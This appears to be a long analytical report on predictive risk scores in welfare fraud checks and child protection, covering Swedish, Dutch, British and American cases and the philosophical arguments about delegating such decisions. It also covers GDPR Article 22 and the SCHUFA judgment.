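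The number of wrongly claimed days is a better measure. In 2017, staff found about 1.5 wrong days per claim selected by the profile and about 0.5 per randomly selected claim. This ratio of roughly three to one is close to the one that the British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculated for its Advances model. Part of the difference may arise because the profile selected longer claims, which contain more days that can be wrong.

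The burden was very uneven. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, including 1,047 chosen at random. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among people without any mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as those with a Swedish background, and those without a degree were more than three times as likely as graduates. Flags on people with a foreign background were correct somewhat more often, as with Amsterdam's first model.

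An older study suggests that the extra attention to women was misplaced. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) estimated that 19% of women's use of the benefit was excessive, compared with 28% of men's. The pattern may have changed by the time the agency introduced the model, but the estimate came from a randomised experiment in 2006, so it did not depend on whom a model or a suspicious caseworker had picked for checks.

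The agency designed its own fairness test, which was very hard to fail. A group failed the first step only if its share among flagged people was at least double or at most half its share in the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. If half the applicants were women, a model could flag nearly three women for every man and still pass this step. When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the whole procedure, the model needed no adjustment.

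In 2018 the agency's supervisory body concluded that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their analysis of the same data in November 2024, and Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using the system. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article. The agency told IMY on 5 September that it had taken the model out of use just over a month earlier, according to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

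The agency gave a different reason for stopping. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* quotes a spokesperson saying the agency wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The agency had no plans to bring the model back, because it now receives absence data from employers and expects the data to be fairly accurate. It does not appear to have published a comparison of the new checks with the model or with random selection. It still uses risk-based selection elsewhere, and its plan for the government describes an existing risk profile for sickness benefit (Försäkringskassan, 2026).

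### Three American child protection tools

Project Milk Carton (2026), a group that investigates American child welfare through public records, reports that the Associated Press story preceding Oregon's decision was mainly about the Allegheny tool, the model for Oregon's own. Oregon therefore stopped using its tool because of doubts about a similar one elsewhere. At the end of June 2022, its screeners went back to Structured Decision Making, a set of written criteria like the one Kentucky uses. Families and lawyers can read and challenge such criteria more easily than a statistical model. Oregon does not appear to have published evidence that its screeners now make better decisions.

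Illinois had stronger evidence against its own tool. Its child protection department used Rapid Safety Feedback, which was supposed to estimate a child's chance of death or serious injury. Project Milk Carton, drawing on Chicago Tribune reporting, says the tool put that chance at 90% or higher for more than 4,100 children. If those scores had been right, at least 3,690 of the children would have died or suffered serious injury. The tool also failed to identify children whose deaths later made the news. The department's director ended its use in December 2017 because it was not reliably finding the most dangerous cases. The department did not need a long trial to find out that a tool this badly calibrated was useless for setting priorities. But the tool's failure does not show how well staff did without it.

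Los Angeles County dropped its first tool, Project AURA, after a pilot that ended in 2014. The tool identified 171 of the highest-risk cases but also produced 3,829 false positives, so about 96% of its flags were wrong. The county concluded that its staff could not respond to so many alerts. It later tried a separate Risk Stratification Model in three offices, reported improvements in child safety by late 2024, and decided to make the model permanent. Improvements during actual use are a better reason to adopt a tool than good results on old records, but the county was judging its own tool, and an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

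More agencies may soon face the same choice. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) describes a $6 million federal programme for pilots of predictive analytics in child welfare. The programme offers up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to state, territorial and tribal agencies, for uses that include risk scores and hotline decisions. Applications closed in July 2026, and the government expected to make the awards around 30 September, with further rounds planned for 2027 and 2028. From the first day, a recipient could randomise which staff see the score, as the Colorado county did. That comparison becomes much harder once every office uses the tool.

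### Britain tries another model

DWP has kept scoring people despite repeated findings of unequal treatment. According to Computer Weekly, a February 2024 internal assessment of a model for Universal Credit payments found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. The department is now testing a different model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

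IBTimes UK reports that staff will make every decision about a claim and that the department will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. The promise to consider alternatives would mean more if the department published the expected result before the trial. Reviews currently find an error in about 21% of cases, so the new model should at least exceed that figure. The department should also report how often a random selection finds an error, how much money each method recovers, and how many correct claims from each group it sends for review. If it publishes only the total savings, nobody can tell whether the model helped, because reviews were already saving money without it.

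### Random checks

DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, dropped its risk profile in 2023 and began choosing students for checks at random. This removes bias from the selection, but caseworkers can still treat students differently during the checks, for example by asking a student with a foreign name more questions.

Selecting cases at random wastes fewer checks where errors are common. In the Swedish agency's closer review of 1,013 randomly selected claims, 26.5% would have led to a wrong payment.

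An agency can also learn things from random checks that it can't learn from targeted ones. From the same review, Arnek and Lovén estimated that 14.8% of all paid days were wrong, worth about 900 million kronor a year. Journalists needed the agency's random sample of 1,047 people to show that women made no more mistakes than men. Random checks may also deter false claims, since nobody can be sure of avoiding them. An agency should keep a share of its checks random, whichever targeted method it uses.

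### Simple published rules

A good rule can find more errors than a model. The Swedish agency once reviewed 500 payments for days on which the parent was also receiving sickness or pregnancy benefit, and 90% of them were wrong. A rule that flags this overlap needs only two records, and the agency could publish it without helping anyone cheat, because parents can avoid the flag only by avoiding the overlap. However, the rule finds only one kind of error.

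Rules about unusual behaviour are less precise. In 2016 the agency looked at parents who had received four or more payments in a month. Staff reviewed the histories of 88 of them and thought 29 looked doubtful. Investigations led to substantial repayments from 27 of the 29. But two-thirds of the people the rule selected had plausible claims, often because their children really were ill a lot. If the agency published this rule, a dishonest parent could avoid selection by stopping at three payments, which is a reason to add random checks.

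### Checking everyone and preventing errors

The Swedish certificate is a rare example of a check applied to everyone. The average number of days per parent rose by almost 7% between 2012 and 2013, just after the certificate ended. Arnek and Lovén could not tell whether it had prevented false claims or discouraged parents who were entitled to the money. A new app had also made claiming easier at about the same time. Checking everyone removes bias in who gets checked, but it is harder on parents who struggle with forms or have an unhelpful nursery.

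Preventing errors can spare people both the check and the debt. The agency attributed 74% of the wrong payments it recorded in 2017 to claimants, who had most often given incorrect information. Caseworkers said that many parents misunderstood the rules or filled in the form incorrectly. A clearer form or a warning before submission would help those parents more than a better fraud model, though these changes would do little to stop people who lie.

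Employers' absence data can help prevent errors as well as detect them. If the form showed parents which days their employer had recorded as absences, they could correct mistakes before the agency paid. But employers normally have until the 12th of the month to file the returns that contain these data, according to a submission to the government by Försäkringskassan (2026), so the agency has to either wait before paying or correct some payments afterwards. Employers can also record the wrong day. The British tax authority's experience with travel records shows why an agency should ask about a mismatch before it stops anyone's payments.

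### What a withdrawn tool leaves behind

Withdrawing a tool changes future decisions but usually leaves past ones in place. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners of abandoned algorithms did not reconsider the decisions they had made with them. Oregon, for example, did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. British exam boards are an exception, since they replaced algorithm-adjusted grades with teachers' assessments. An agency that withdraws a tool because of a serious fault should at least identify the people whose cases are still open or who are still repaying a debt.

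The records can preserve the tool's pattern of selection. When the Swedish agency found an error in certain high-risk claims, it checked the same person's later claims for a period, which led to more than 5,500 follow-up checks in 2017. If the agency later treats a previous error as a warning sign, the feedback loop can continue without the model. To avoid this, an agency should note in each record how it selected the case, and account for that before using the records in a new rule or model.

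Thresholds and habits can also remain after the software is withdrawn. From late 2016, the Swedish agency automatically sent a claim to a fraud investigation if it contained an error, had a high risk score and came from someone who had already used the benefit to a certain extent. A caseworker no longer judged whether the error looked deliberate. If an agency removes the score from such a procedure, someone has to make that judgement again, possibly after years without practice. If it just replaces the score with another trigger, it keeps the assumption that a risky claimant's mistake is probably intentional.

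Such dependence makes tools harder to withdraw, and Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for a replacement procedure in advance. When American courts stopped algorithms that allocated home care, officials had to devise new assessments in a hurry.

The vendor may also sell the same product elsewhere. Dozens of American cities still had contracts for the predictive policing software PredPol after others had dropped it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, the company renamed itself Geolitica. Redden and colleagues recommend that any agency introducing an automated system account publicly for earlier failures of similar systems. Agencies that withdraw a system have to publish what went wrong to make this possible.

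### When an agency should stop

An agency should keep a repaired tool only if five conditions hold. The first is that someone has located the fault. If the agency knows only that the scores are absurd, it has to guess whether to correct the code, find a new label or collect better data when it retrains the tool.

The agency must also be able to measure the outcome independently of its past decisions. A documented overpayment is a suitable outcome if investigators don't know how the agency selected the claim. Placement in foster care is much less suitable, because the agency decides whom to place. A tool that predicts placements accurately may only be reproducing the agency's past decisions. The hospital records in the Colorado trial came closer to measuring harm to children.

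The repaired tool should then beat both the caseworkers and random selection on live cases, by a margin the agency sets in advance. Beating random selection alone is too easy, as the Swedish and British figures show. The margin should cover the cost of maintaining the tool. When the agency sets it, it should also set a limit on the difference between groups.

An agency must be able to reverse the effects of a wrong flag. A benefit office can do this by continuing payments during an investigation and deleting the record of suspicion afterwards. A child protection agency can't fully undo the effects of separating a family, so it should demand a larger margin or use the score only to offer help.

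Finally, a named person or team must be responsible for upkeep, with a budget, a date for the next test and the power to switch the tool off. Nobody had this role for OxRec, the Dutch reoffending score, and its errors lasted for years.

If wrong flags are already causing serious harm, an agency should stop using the tool at once, without waiting to complete a trial. It should then test the repaired tool silently, so that the scores don't affect anyone, and move to a live trial only if the tool does well.

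### A comparison of 1,000 investigations

Suppose a benefit office randomly divides 60,000 claims into three pools of 20,000. In each pool, half the claimants belong to group A and half to group B. The tool selects 1,000 claims from the first pool, caseworkers select 1,000 from the second, and a lottery selects 1,000 from the third. Investigators don't know which method selected a claim.

The office sets two requirements in advance. The tool must find at least 50 more errors than the caseworkers, because maintaining it costs about as much as 50 average errors. Among people whose claims are correct, those in group A must be no more than 1.25 times as likely to be investigated as those in group B. The office runs the trial once with the original tool and again after retraining it. For simplicity, the caseworkers' results and the lottery's results don't change between trials.

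| Method | Errors found | Wrong investigations | Of these, group A | Of these, group B | Ratio A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 300 | 700 | 470 | 230 | 2.0 |
| Retrained tool | 265 | 735 | 385 | 350 | 1.1 |
| Caseworkers | 240 | 760 | 420 | 340 | 1.2 |
| Lottery | 100 | 900 | 450 | 450 | 1.0 |

The lottery finds 50 errors in each group, so about 9,000 people per group in each pool have correct claims, and the numbers of wrong investigations in the two groups can be compared directly. The original tool finds 60 more errors than the caseworkers but fails the second requirement, because it wrongly selects people in group A twice as often as people in the other group. A higher error rate in group A is unlikely to explain the difference, since the lottery shows no sign of one.

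Retraining closes most of the gap, but the retrained tool finds 35 fewer errors than the original. It still causes fewer wrong investigations than the caseworkers and has a smaller gap, but it finds only 25 more errors than they do, half the required margin. With 1,000 investigations per method, the plausible range for the true difference runs from 13 fewer errors to 63 more, so the advantage may be due to chance. The office should withdraw the tool, even though it finds more than two and a half times as many errors as the lottery. If the tool were free to maintain, a larger trial would be a reasonable alternative.

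Setting the margin before seeing the table prevents a manager from choosing a margin of 20 errors to keep the tool, or 30 to drop it.

The caseworkers only just meet the limit for the gap between groups, so the office should continue to measure their decisions after the withdrawal. It could let them choose 900 of every 1,000 investigations and leave the other 100 to the lottery. At the rates in the table, that would find about 226 errors instead of 240, but over several years the office would learn whether the two groups still make mistakes equally often and whether its caseworkers select them fairly.

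## Whether some decisions should never be delegated

In the invented trial of 60,000 claims, the office would have kept the retrained tool if it had met both requirements. Some critics would still have objected, because they think it is wrong to rely on a risk score for certain decisions, even one that results in fewer mistakes than caseworkers make and spreads them more fairly.

Some calls for a ban are less absolute. According to Hilde Weerts in Cursor, Amnesty International holds that the Dutch government has used such algorithms so badly that it might be better to stop altogether. Weerts partly agrees, but thinks a government could use them properly in some cases. They disagree about competence, and a good record could settle that. Hans de Zwart's objection to using Amsterdam's model on welfare applicants at all is more fundamental, because no test could answer it.

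### Three different bans

Critics who object in principle may want to forbid quite different things:

| Ban | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| On fully automated decisions | A computer makes the final decision alone | Scores that select cases or inform a caseworker |
| On scores at any stage | Any use of a risk score, even to choose whose claim to check | Random checks, fixed rules and caseworkers' own judgement |
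| On predictive coercion | Detaining people, removing their children or restricting them because of what they are likely to do | Scores that direct help, and checks for errors that a claim already contains |

The ban on predictive coercion applies to people as much as to computers. A bail judge who jails a defendant because he seems likely to reoffend breaks it even if the judge uses no software. One argument for the ban is that a prediction treats a person as the product of causes and ignores their ability to choose. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), a paper that compares predictive policing with software that searches video for evidence of a particular crime, rejects that argument. It points out that behaviour is predictable partly because of people's character and circumstances, so predicting it does not deny that they are agents. A man who predicts that his sister will keep her promise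 does not disrespect her. Any wrong lies in coercing her, for example by locking her up because she will probably break the promise, since she could still decide to keep it.

### Judgement on one's own case

The premise of the argument from individual justice is that the state must judge a person's own case before it burdens them. A risk score is based on how often an outcome occurred among people with similar records, so an agency that acts on the score burdens someone because of what other people did. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, concludes that predictive algorithms in courts are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

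Caseworkers generalise too, because nobody can predict what one person will do without comparing that person with others. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan give an example in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. A highly skilled driver pays more for insurance because she owns a bright red sports car, a type that is often in accidents. Even if the insurer installs a device and bases her price on how she drives, it can judge the risk of her driving style only from the records of other drivers. In the same way, a probation officer who thinks a new job will keep a man out of trouble has learned this from other men.

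This reply defeats the argument in its pure form, but not the more modest complaint that a decision left out something relevant. In one automated home-care assessment, the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that decision-makers may leave out information that costs more to collect than it is worth. Barocas and colleagues answer that people can often supply the missing fact easily, and that the agency's estimate of the costs should not automatically settle the matter. This is a good reason to let people add facts before a decision takes effect, but it does not rule out using scores.

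The argument is stronger when an agency has to establish what someone has already done. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds, while a friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen was not blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but something went wrong with the friend's eyesight, because only her belief depends on the screen's actual colour.

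Suppose that 90 of every 100 people with a certain combination of income and addresses have lied on their benefit forms. If an office penalised everyone with that combination, the ten honest people could do nothing to avoid the penalty, because the evidence against them would be the same whether or not they had lied. Huq accepts that penalties based on such evidence do not deter, but he considers deterrence the state's interest, not grounds for an individual to object. Individuals do have grounds to object, though, because honest people have an interest in being able to avoid penalties by telling the truth. The office can use the combination to choose which claims to check, but to penalise someone it needs evidence about that person's claim, such as a payslip.

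### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

When the state burdens people, they should be able to learn why and dispute the grounds, and someone should have to answer for the decision if the grounds are bad. On this argument, a score cannot make the decision, because it comes without reasons and cannot be held responsible. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that individuals need explanations to pursue their interests and challenge mistakes. Seth Lazar, another philosopher, argues that the public must be able to tell whether those in power are using it legitimately. Henk Kroon, who assists welfare recipients in Amsterdam, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters he feared that the city's model would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

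Software can also obscure who made the rule. Barocas and colleagues, summarising the legal scholar Danielle Citron, explain that programmers who turn a policy into code may make mistakes or fill gaps in a vague policy with their own choices. They then decide what the policy is, although nobody gave them that authority. The person affected sees only a result that no one seems to have decided. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years because of faulty software.

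The strongest objection is that a simple published model may give better reasons than an official's impression. With OxRec's parameters, a man could see that a record of drug misuse had raised his score, check the record and dispute the weight. If a caseworker just found him evasive, he would have much less to dispute. Huq adds that officials often give no reasons at all, for example when the police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. The reasons built into a model are also harder to change afterwards to suit the result.

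Pointing out that officials sometimes give no reasons is a weak defence of a model that provides none. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, quoted by Barocas and colleagues, argues that institutions demand reasons from people precisely because nobody can observe their thinking. Even a published formula can explain a score without justifying it. If people in a certain neighbourhood reoffended more often, that explains why a resident's score went up, but not why his address should count against him.

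*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) makes a stricter demand for answerability. It uses the term "Non-Delegable Core", from earlier work by Engin and Hand, for decisions that are legitimate only if a person with authority takes part in making them, rather than just supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards. One objection is that people wrote the rules, so the computer's decisions are still theirs. The paper replies that the core consists of decisions for which no one can write adequate rules in advance, so the people who wrote the rules have not decided the unforeseen case. Another objection is that a second AI system could oversee the first. The paper replies that this might make the outputs easier to account for, but there would still be no person responsible.

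Both replies are reasonable, but they leave a rather small core of decisions that should never be delegated. Rules can settle which 1,000 of 20,000 claims to check, but they often can't settle whether a particular child can safely stay at home. The requirement that someone be present also needs more defence than it gets. Ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never see, and a director who approved a tool, published its error rates and could lose her job over them might be more answerable than an anonymous caseworker.

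A person who signs a decision may still be unable to defend it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use generative AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The system analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee then signs or revises the ruling. The aim was to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. The plan complies with a ban on fully automated decisions, but a referee can hardly study a contested case in five minutes. Signing is also easier than disagreeing, because the department investigates only when the referee disagrees with the system.

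### Being heard by a person

A parent who may lose custody of a child wants to tell their side to someone who can understand what the loss would mean. Being heard may matter even if it doesn't change the outcome. If people have an interest in being heard in this way, and no calculation can satisfy it, then deciding by score alone wrongs them even when the decision is correct.

Huq doubts that this can support a general right to a human decision. He points out that meeting an official can be humiliating, especially in welfare offices and criminal courts that process people quickly. A powerful stranger discusses your failings, perhaps in public, and may dislike you. An impersonal calculation might preserve more dignity. He also suspects that the wish for human contact will fade as people grow used to machines.

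A Dutch welfare case gives his doubts some support, because the claimant received plenty of human attention and none of it was respectful. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, learned that a neighbour who worked at the local social service office had been secretly watching her home. He had recorded visits from a male friend, who could in theory have been giving her money, and the office stopped her benefits. The Pulitzer Center reports that she won in court.

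However, bad treatment by officials shows that people need better hearings, not that hearings are worthless. An agency can give an overworked caseworker more time to listen, but it can't make a score listen. Huq also admits that he has no complete answer to the view that a state is legitimate only if people can take part personally in decisions about them, though he doesn't find that view compelling.

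His other objection is that human review can make decisions worse. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly disqualified from housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. A right to such a review would attract people with weak cases, and those with money or education would probably use it most. Officials given more discretion may also use it unevenly. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. These are serious drawbacks of showing people respect through a hearing, but they don't refute the argument for doing so, which doesn't depend on hearings making decisions more accurate.

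The argument also covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It supports a hearing before an agency refuses a benefit, restricts someone's freedom or removes a child, but not a ban on scores at every stage. Amsterdam's caseworkers did not need to meet applicants to sort their applications, so a model that takes over the sorting need not deprive anyone of a hearing.

### One mistake, many times

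One argument against delegating some decisions to an algorithm is based on scale and power. A fault in a score affects every case it applies to, while different caseworkers make different mistakes. Barocas and colleagues cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who note that government has a monopoly over many important decisions. If a bank wrongly rejects someone, they can try another bank, but someone wrongly denied welfare benefits has no other government to apply to.

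The effect can be large even when the error rates are equal. Suppose that 10,000 honest people receive a benefit, and that a model and the caseworkers would each wrongly flag 10% of them every year. If their records stay the same, the model flags the same 1,000 people every year. If the caseworkers' mistakes are random, they flag a different 1,000 each time, and a given person's chance of being flagged five years in a row is 1 in 100,000. Real caseworkers share some habits and prejudices, so the actual difference would be smaller, but a false positive rate measured in a single year would not show it.

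The reply is that a correction also applies to every later case. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) observes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. But someone has to find the fault first, which took years with OxRec, and the people it affects most may have little power to demand that anyone look for it. In the meantime, an agency can limit the harm by capping how often it flags the same person without finding anything.

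Scores also make state power easier to use. Huq accepts that requiring a person in each decision can slow the state down, and that this is sometimes desirable. But a state that relies on people can be intrusive too. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant's home. Huq also doubts that an individual right would correct an imbalance of power, because the people who would have to invoke it are scattered and dependent on the agency. A legal limit on the number of investigations, or on the records an agency may combine, would protect people who never complain.

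### An oracle, a formula and a lottery

Three imaginary procedures help identify the objection behind each argument. The first is an oracle that is never wrong. In the second, an official calculates the algorithm's score by hand and always follows it. The third is a lottery. Suppose an agency uses each procedure to make a serious final decision, such as whether to stop a benefit or take a child into care. The test is whether the argument still counts against the procedure.

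| Argument | Oracle | Official with the formula | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Fails for past acts, but survives for future ones | Survives | Survives |
| Reasons and answerability | Survives | Partly survives | Survives |
| Being heard | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Scale and power | Partly survives, because the power remains but the errors do not | Survives | Mostly fails |

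If the oracle reports that a woman lied about her income, the report is about her own case and is correct. But neither she nor the public can know this, so the demand for reasons remains. She may also want to explain why she lied.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction that a father will injure his child would not by itself justify removing the child, because it shows only what would happen if the state did nothing. Treatment for the father's drinking might still make the home safe. Binns makes a related point when he compares prediction systems with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can predict everything. He argues that a causal model explains the world as it is, including its injustices, but justice also requires people to imagine how it could be different.

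Under some existing laws, accurate prediction is not enough to justify using a piece of information. Barocas and colleagues describe research by Barbara Kiviat on American states that restrict how car insurers use events such as the death of a spouse or child. Such a loss can cause financial trouble and so make an insurance claim more likely, but the person is not to blame for it.

An official who applies the formula reaches the same results as the computer. The decision letter then carries a person's name, but that person can't explain the weights or respond to anything outside the formula. Most of the objections therefore apply whether an official or a computer uses the formula. A ban on fully automated decisions protects people only if the official has the authority and the time to depart from the score.

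An exception applies when the law leaves no discretion. Huq contrasts a speed limit of 50 miles an hour with an instruction to drive reasonably. If a benefit depends only on age and recorded income, an official can properly apply the rule mechanically, and so can a computer. The claimant mainly needs a way to correct errors such as a wrong date of birth.

It would be clearly wrong to decide by lottery which parents keep their children. But DUO now selects students for checks at random, which seems acceptable even though nobody first considers the student's case, gives a personal reason or holds a hearing. If these omissions do not wrong the student, they cannot by themselves make it wrong to select students with a score. A lottery does have the advantage that it implies no suspicion and spreads the burden evenly, and an agency should count this when comparing it with a score. But this is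 also a reason to prefer a lottery to caseworkers who select students on suspicion.

### Comparing machines with officials as they are

Cary Coglianese, a law professor who developed his position with Alicia Lai, rejects the search for decisions that machines must never make. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he treats human judgement as another kind of algorithm, with its own faults, and asks which kind does better. If a machine does better on the dimensions that matter, he sees at least an initial case against a right to a human decision. He thinks people may one day claim a right to machine decisions. Huq similarly proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would have to be accurate and respect privacy, equality and due process.

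Coglianese is right that critics shouldn't compare a real model with an ideal official who is patient, wise and never tired. Research on accuracy often supports him, though the Dane County judge did better than the score. His business examples are less convincing. He reports that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute. But eBay customers can shop elsewhere, and eBay has no power to take away their children, as a child welfare agency does.

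The comparison can also leave out part of what an official does. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that people who argue from human error tend to overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. Barocas and colleagues argue that a model should be compared with a whole bureaucracy, including its rules, required reasons and appeals, rather than with one person's unaided judgement. A model may predict better than a caseworker but replace a procedure in which claimants could correct their files. Coglianese's test is still right if it compares the complete procedures and counts the chance to be heard among the results.

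Both he and Huq make an exception for fundamental value choices. In 2020 Huq based this partly on the technical limits of machine learning, which was good at prediction but could not settle ethical questions. The case for human responsibility does not depend on such limits, and they are a weak basis for a permanent ban. The Nevada system already drafts an analysis of contested claims, and later systems may do it better.

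### What benefit recipients think

Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. The American sample was nationally representative, and about a fifth of it received benefits. In Britain, half the participants were on Universal Credit. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim.

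Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy in return for a quicker answer, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant to accept AI than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at guessing non-recipients' views. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human administrator increased trust only slightly.

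Most of these choices don't show whether people value a human decision for its own sake, because the AI in the scenarios made more mistakes. Someone who can't afford to lose a benefit has good reason to reject such an AI. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was equally fast and accurate, which is stronger evidence. But the survey covered hypothetical decisions on benefits, not a score that only selects claims for checks. The British participants' answers also don't show whether they would still prefer the caseworker if the caseworker made more mistakes.

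Opinion can settle some questions. Only claimants can say whether they feel heard, and they know best whether eight weeks without money is worse than a greater risk of rejection. Because other people misjudge their views, officials should ask claimants before building a tool, as Amsterdam did with its Participation Council. An agency also has to consider whether people will trust it enough to apply. The surveys found that people who resented AI in welfare decisions had less trust in governments that used it.

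But a preference does not establish a right, and individuals would still have a claim to a fair hearing even if a majority favoured a score. Shany (2023) found that advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Surveys mainly provide evidence about political support.

Public opinion also can't show which method works better. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for identifying defective water pipes. According to Huq, the people who made the choices instead found far fewer defective pipes. Benefits such as a hearing might justify less accurate decisions about people, but Flint's residents gained none of these benefits because the decisions were about pipes.

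### Whether high stakes call for people or for accuracy

Avoidable mistakes do more harm when a decision is more important, which weakens the criticism, often made, that some decisions are too important to leave to an algorithm. Suppose that a county has to decide which of 1,000 children to remove from their homes. Caseworkers alone would separate 60 families needlessly and leave 30 children in serious danger, while the figures for a score alone would be 40 and 20. Insisting on caseworkers alone would then mean that 20 more families are separated needlessly and 10 more children are left in serious danger. Anyone who wants to keep scores out of such decisions must accept that additional harm or show how the county can avoid it.

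The county may be able to give the family both a hearing and a more accurate decision by giving caseworkers the score and leaving the decision to them. In the Colorado trial, caseworkers with a score appear to have done better than the score would have done alone. If the county's caseworkers do worse than the score alone, a hearing before an accountable person can justify some loss of accuracy, but hardly ten more children in serious danger. If the loss is that large, the county should give the score more influence and still let the parents respond before it separates the family.

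When the stakes are high, beating the alternative is also not enough to make a mediocre score trustworthy. Barocas and colleagues put the AUC of a typical model at 0.7 to 0.8 and ask how accurate a prediction must be to justify using it at all. They offer no threshold, and a single one would make little sense because a score good enough to decide which report a caseworker reads first may be far too weak to justify removing a child.

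A complete ban on scores is hard to defend when agencies use them to sort cases, because the arguments for a hearing are weak there and a better ranking can help agencies find more children in danger. A ban on fully automated decisions is much easier to defend when an agency is about to find someone guilty of fraud, detain them or separate a family, provided an official has time to listen and can change the outcome.

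The ban on predictive coercion is too broad for child protection, because a county can't wait for a baby to be injured after a parent has threatened to kill it. The case for the ban is stronger in criminal justice. A man who has served his sentence has a strong objection to further detention for a crime he may never commit, whether the prediction comes from OxRec or an experienced probation officer.

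## What the law requires

European law contains a limited ban on fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them similarly seriously. The right doesn't depend on the tool's accuracy, so an agency can break the rule by relying solely on an excellent score, even though it could comply while using a poor one that its staff mostly ignore. Criminal justice bodies come under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

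### When a person has to decide

Article 22 allows exceptions in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A benefit office will usually need the third, because someone who depends on the money can hardly refuse consent freely. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of what a law may authorise.

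The leading case on when a score counts as a decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its factors and weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise nobody would have to explain a refusal properly, because the German credit agency SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court relied on the German court's account that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A different finding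 about how banks use scores could have changed the result.

The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. A law that authorises an exception must require sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a right to challenge the decision before a person. An agency would struggle to rely on such a law if it knowingly left a discriminatory fault in its tool.

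### An agency that follows the score in 95% of cases

Suppose that a benefit office scores 1,000 applications. The score recommends refusing 100 and paying 900, and staff follow it 950 times. That sounds like strong reliance, but the SCHUFA judgment turned on what happened to people with bad scores, and the 95% figure doesn't show that:

| Where staff depart from the score | Refused, of the 100 with a bad score |
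|---|---|
| 50 times among the 100 | 50 |
| 5 times among the 100, 45 times among the 900 | 95 |
| 50 times among the 900 | 100 |

In the first row, a bad score leads to refusal only half the time, which is far from "almost all cases". The other two rows fit the judgment much better.

As with OxRec, frequent agreement between staff and the score doesn't prove that the score decided the cases. To find out, the office would have to let staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score. If they then refused about 93 of every 100 people with a bad score, the score would be having little effect on decisions, but if they refused 40, it would be playing the determining role that the CJEU described.

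The office could also argue that its case is different because it calculates the score itself. The court was worried about a gap in protection when an applicant, a credit agency and a bank are all involved. An office that both scores and decides has all the information and can't shift responsibility to anyone else. A court might therefore treat the score as preparation and ask whether the official's decision was automated in practice. If officials approve nearly every recommended refusal within seconds, the court would probably find that it was. The judgment applies more directly if a company or another department supplies the score.

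The consequences of the score matter too. Refusing a benefit clearly has a legal effect. Selecting an application for a check that delays payment by a day may not be serious enough, but stopping payments during the check probably is.

If Article 22 applies, the office needs a law that authorises the process, or staff who really decide. Retraining the model would not meet this requirement and could make the legal position worse, because staff have more reason to follow an accurate score.

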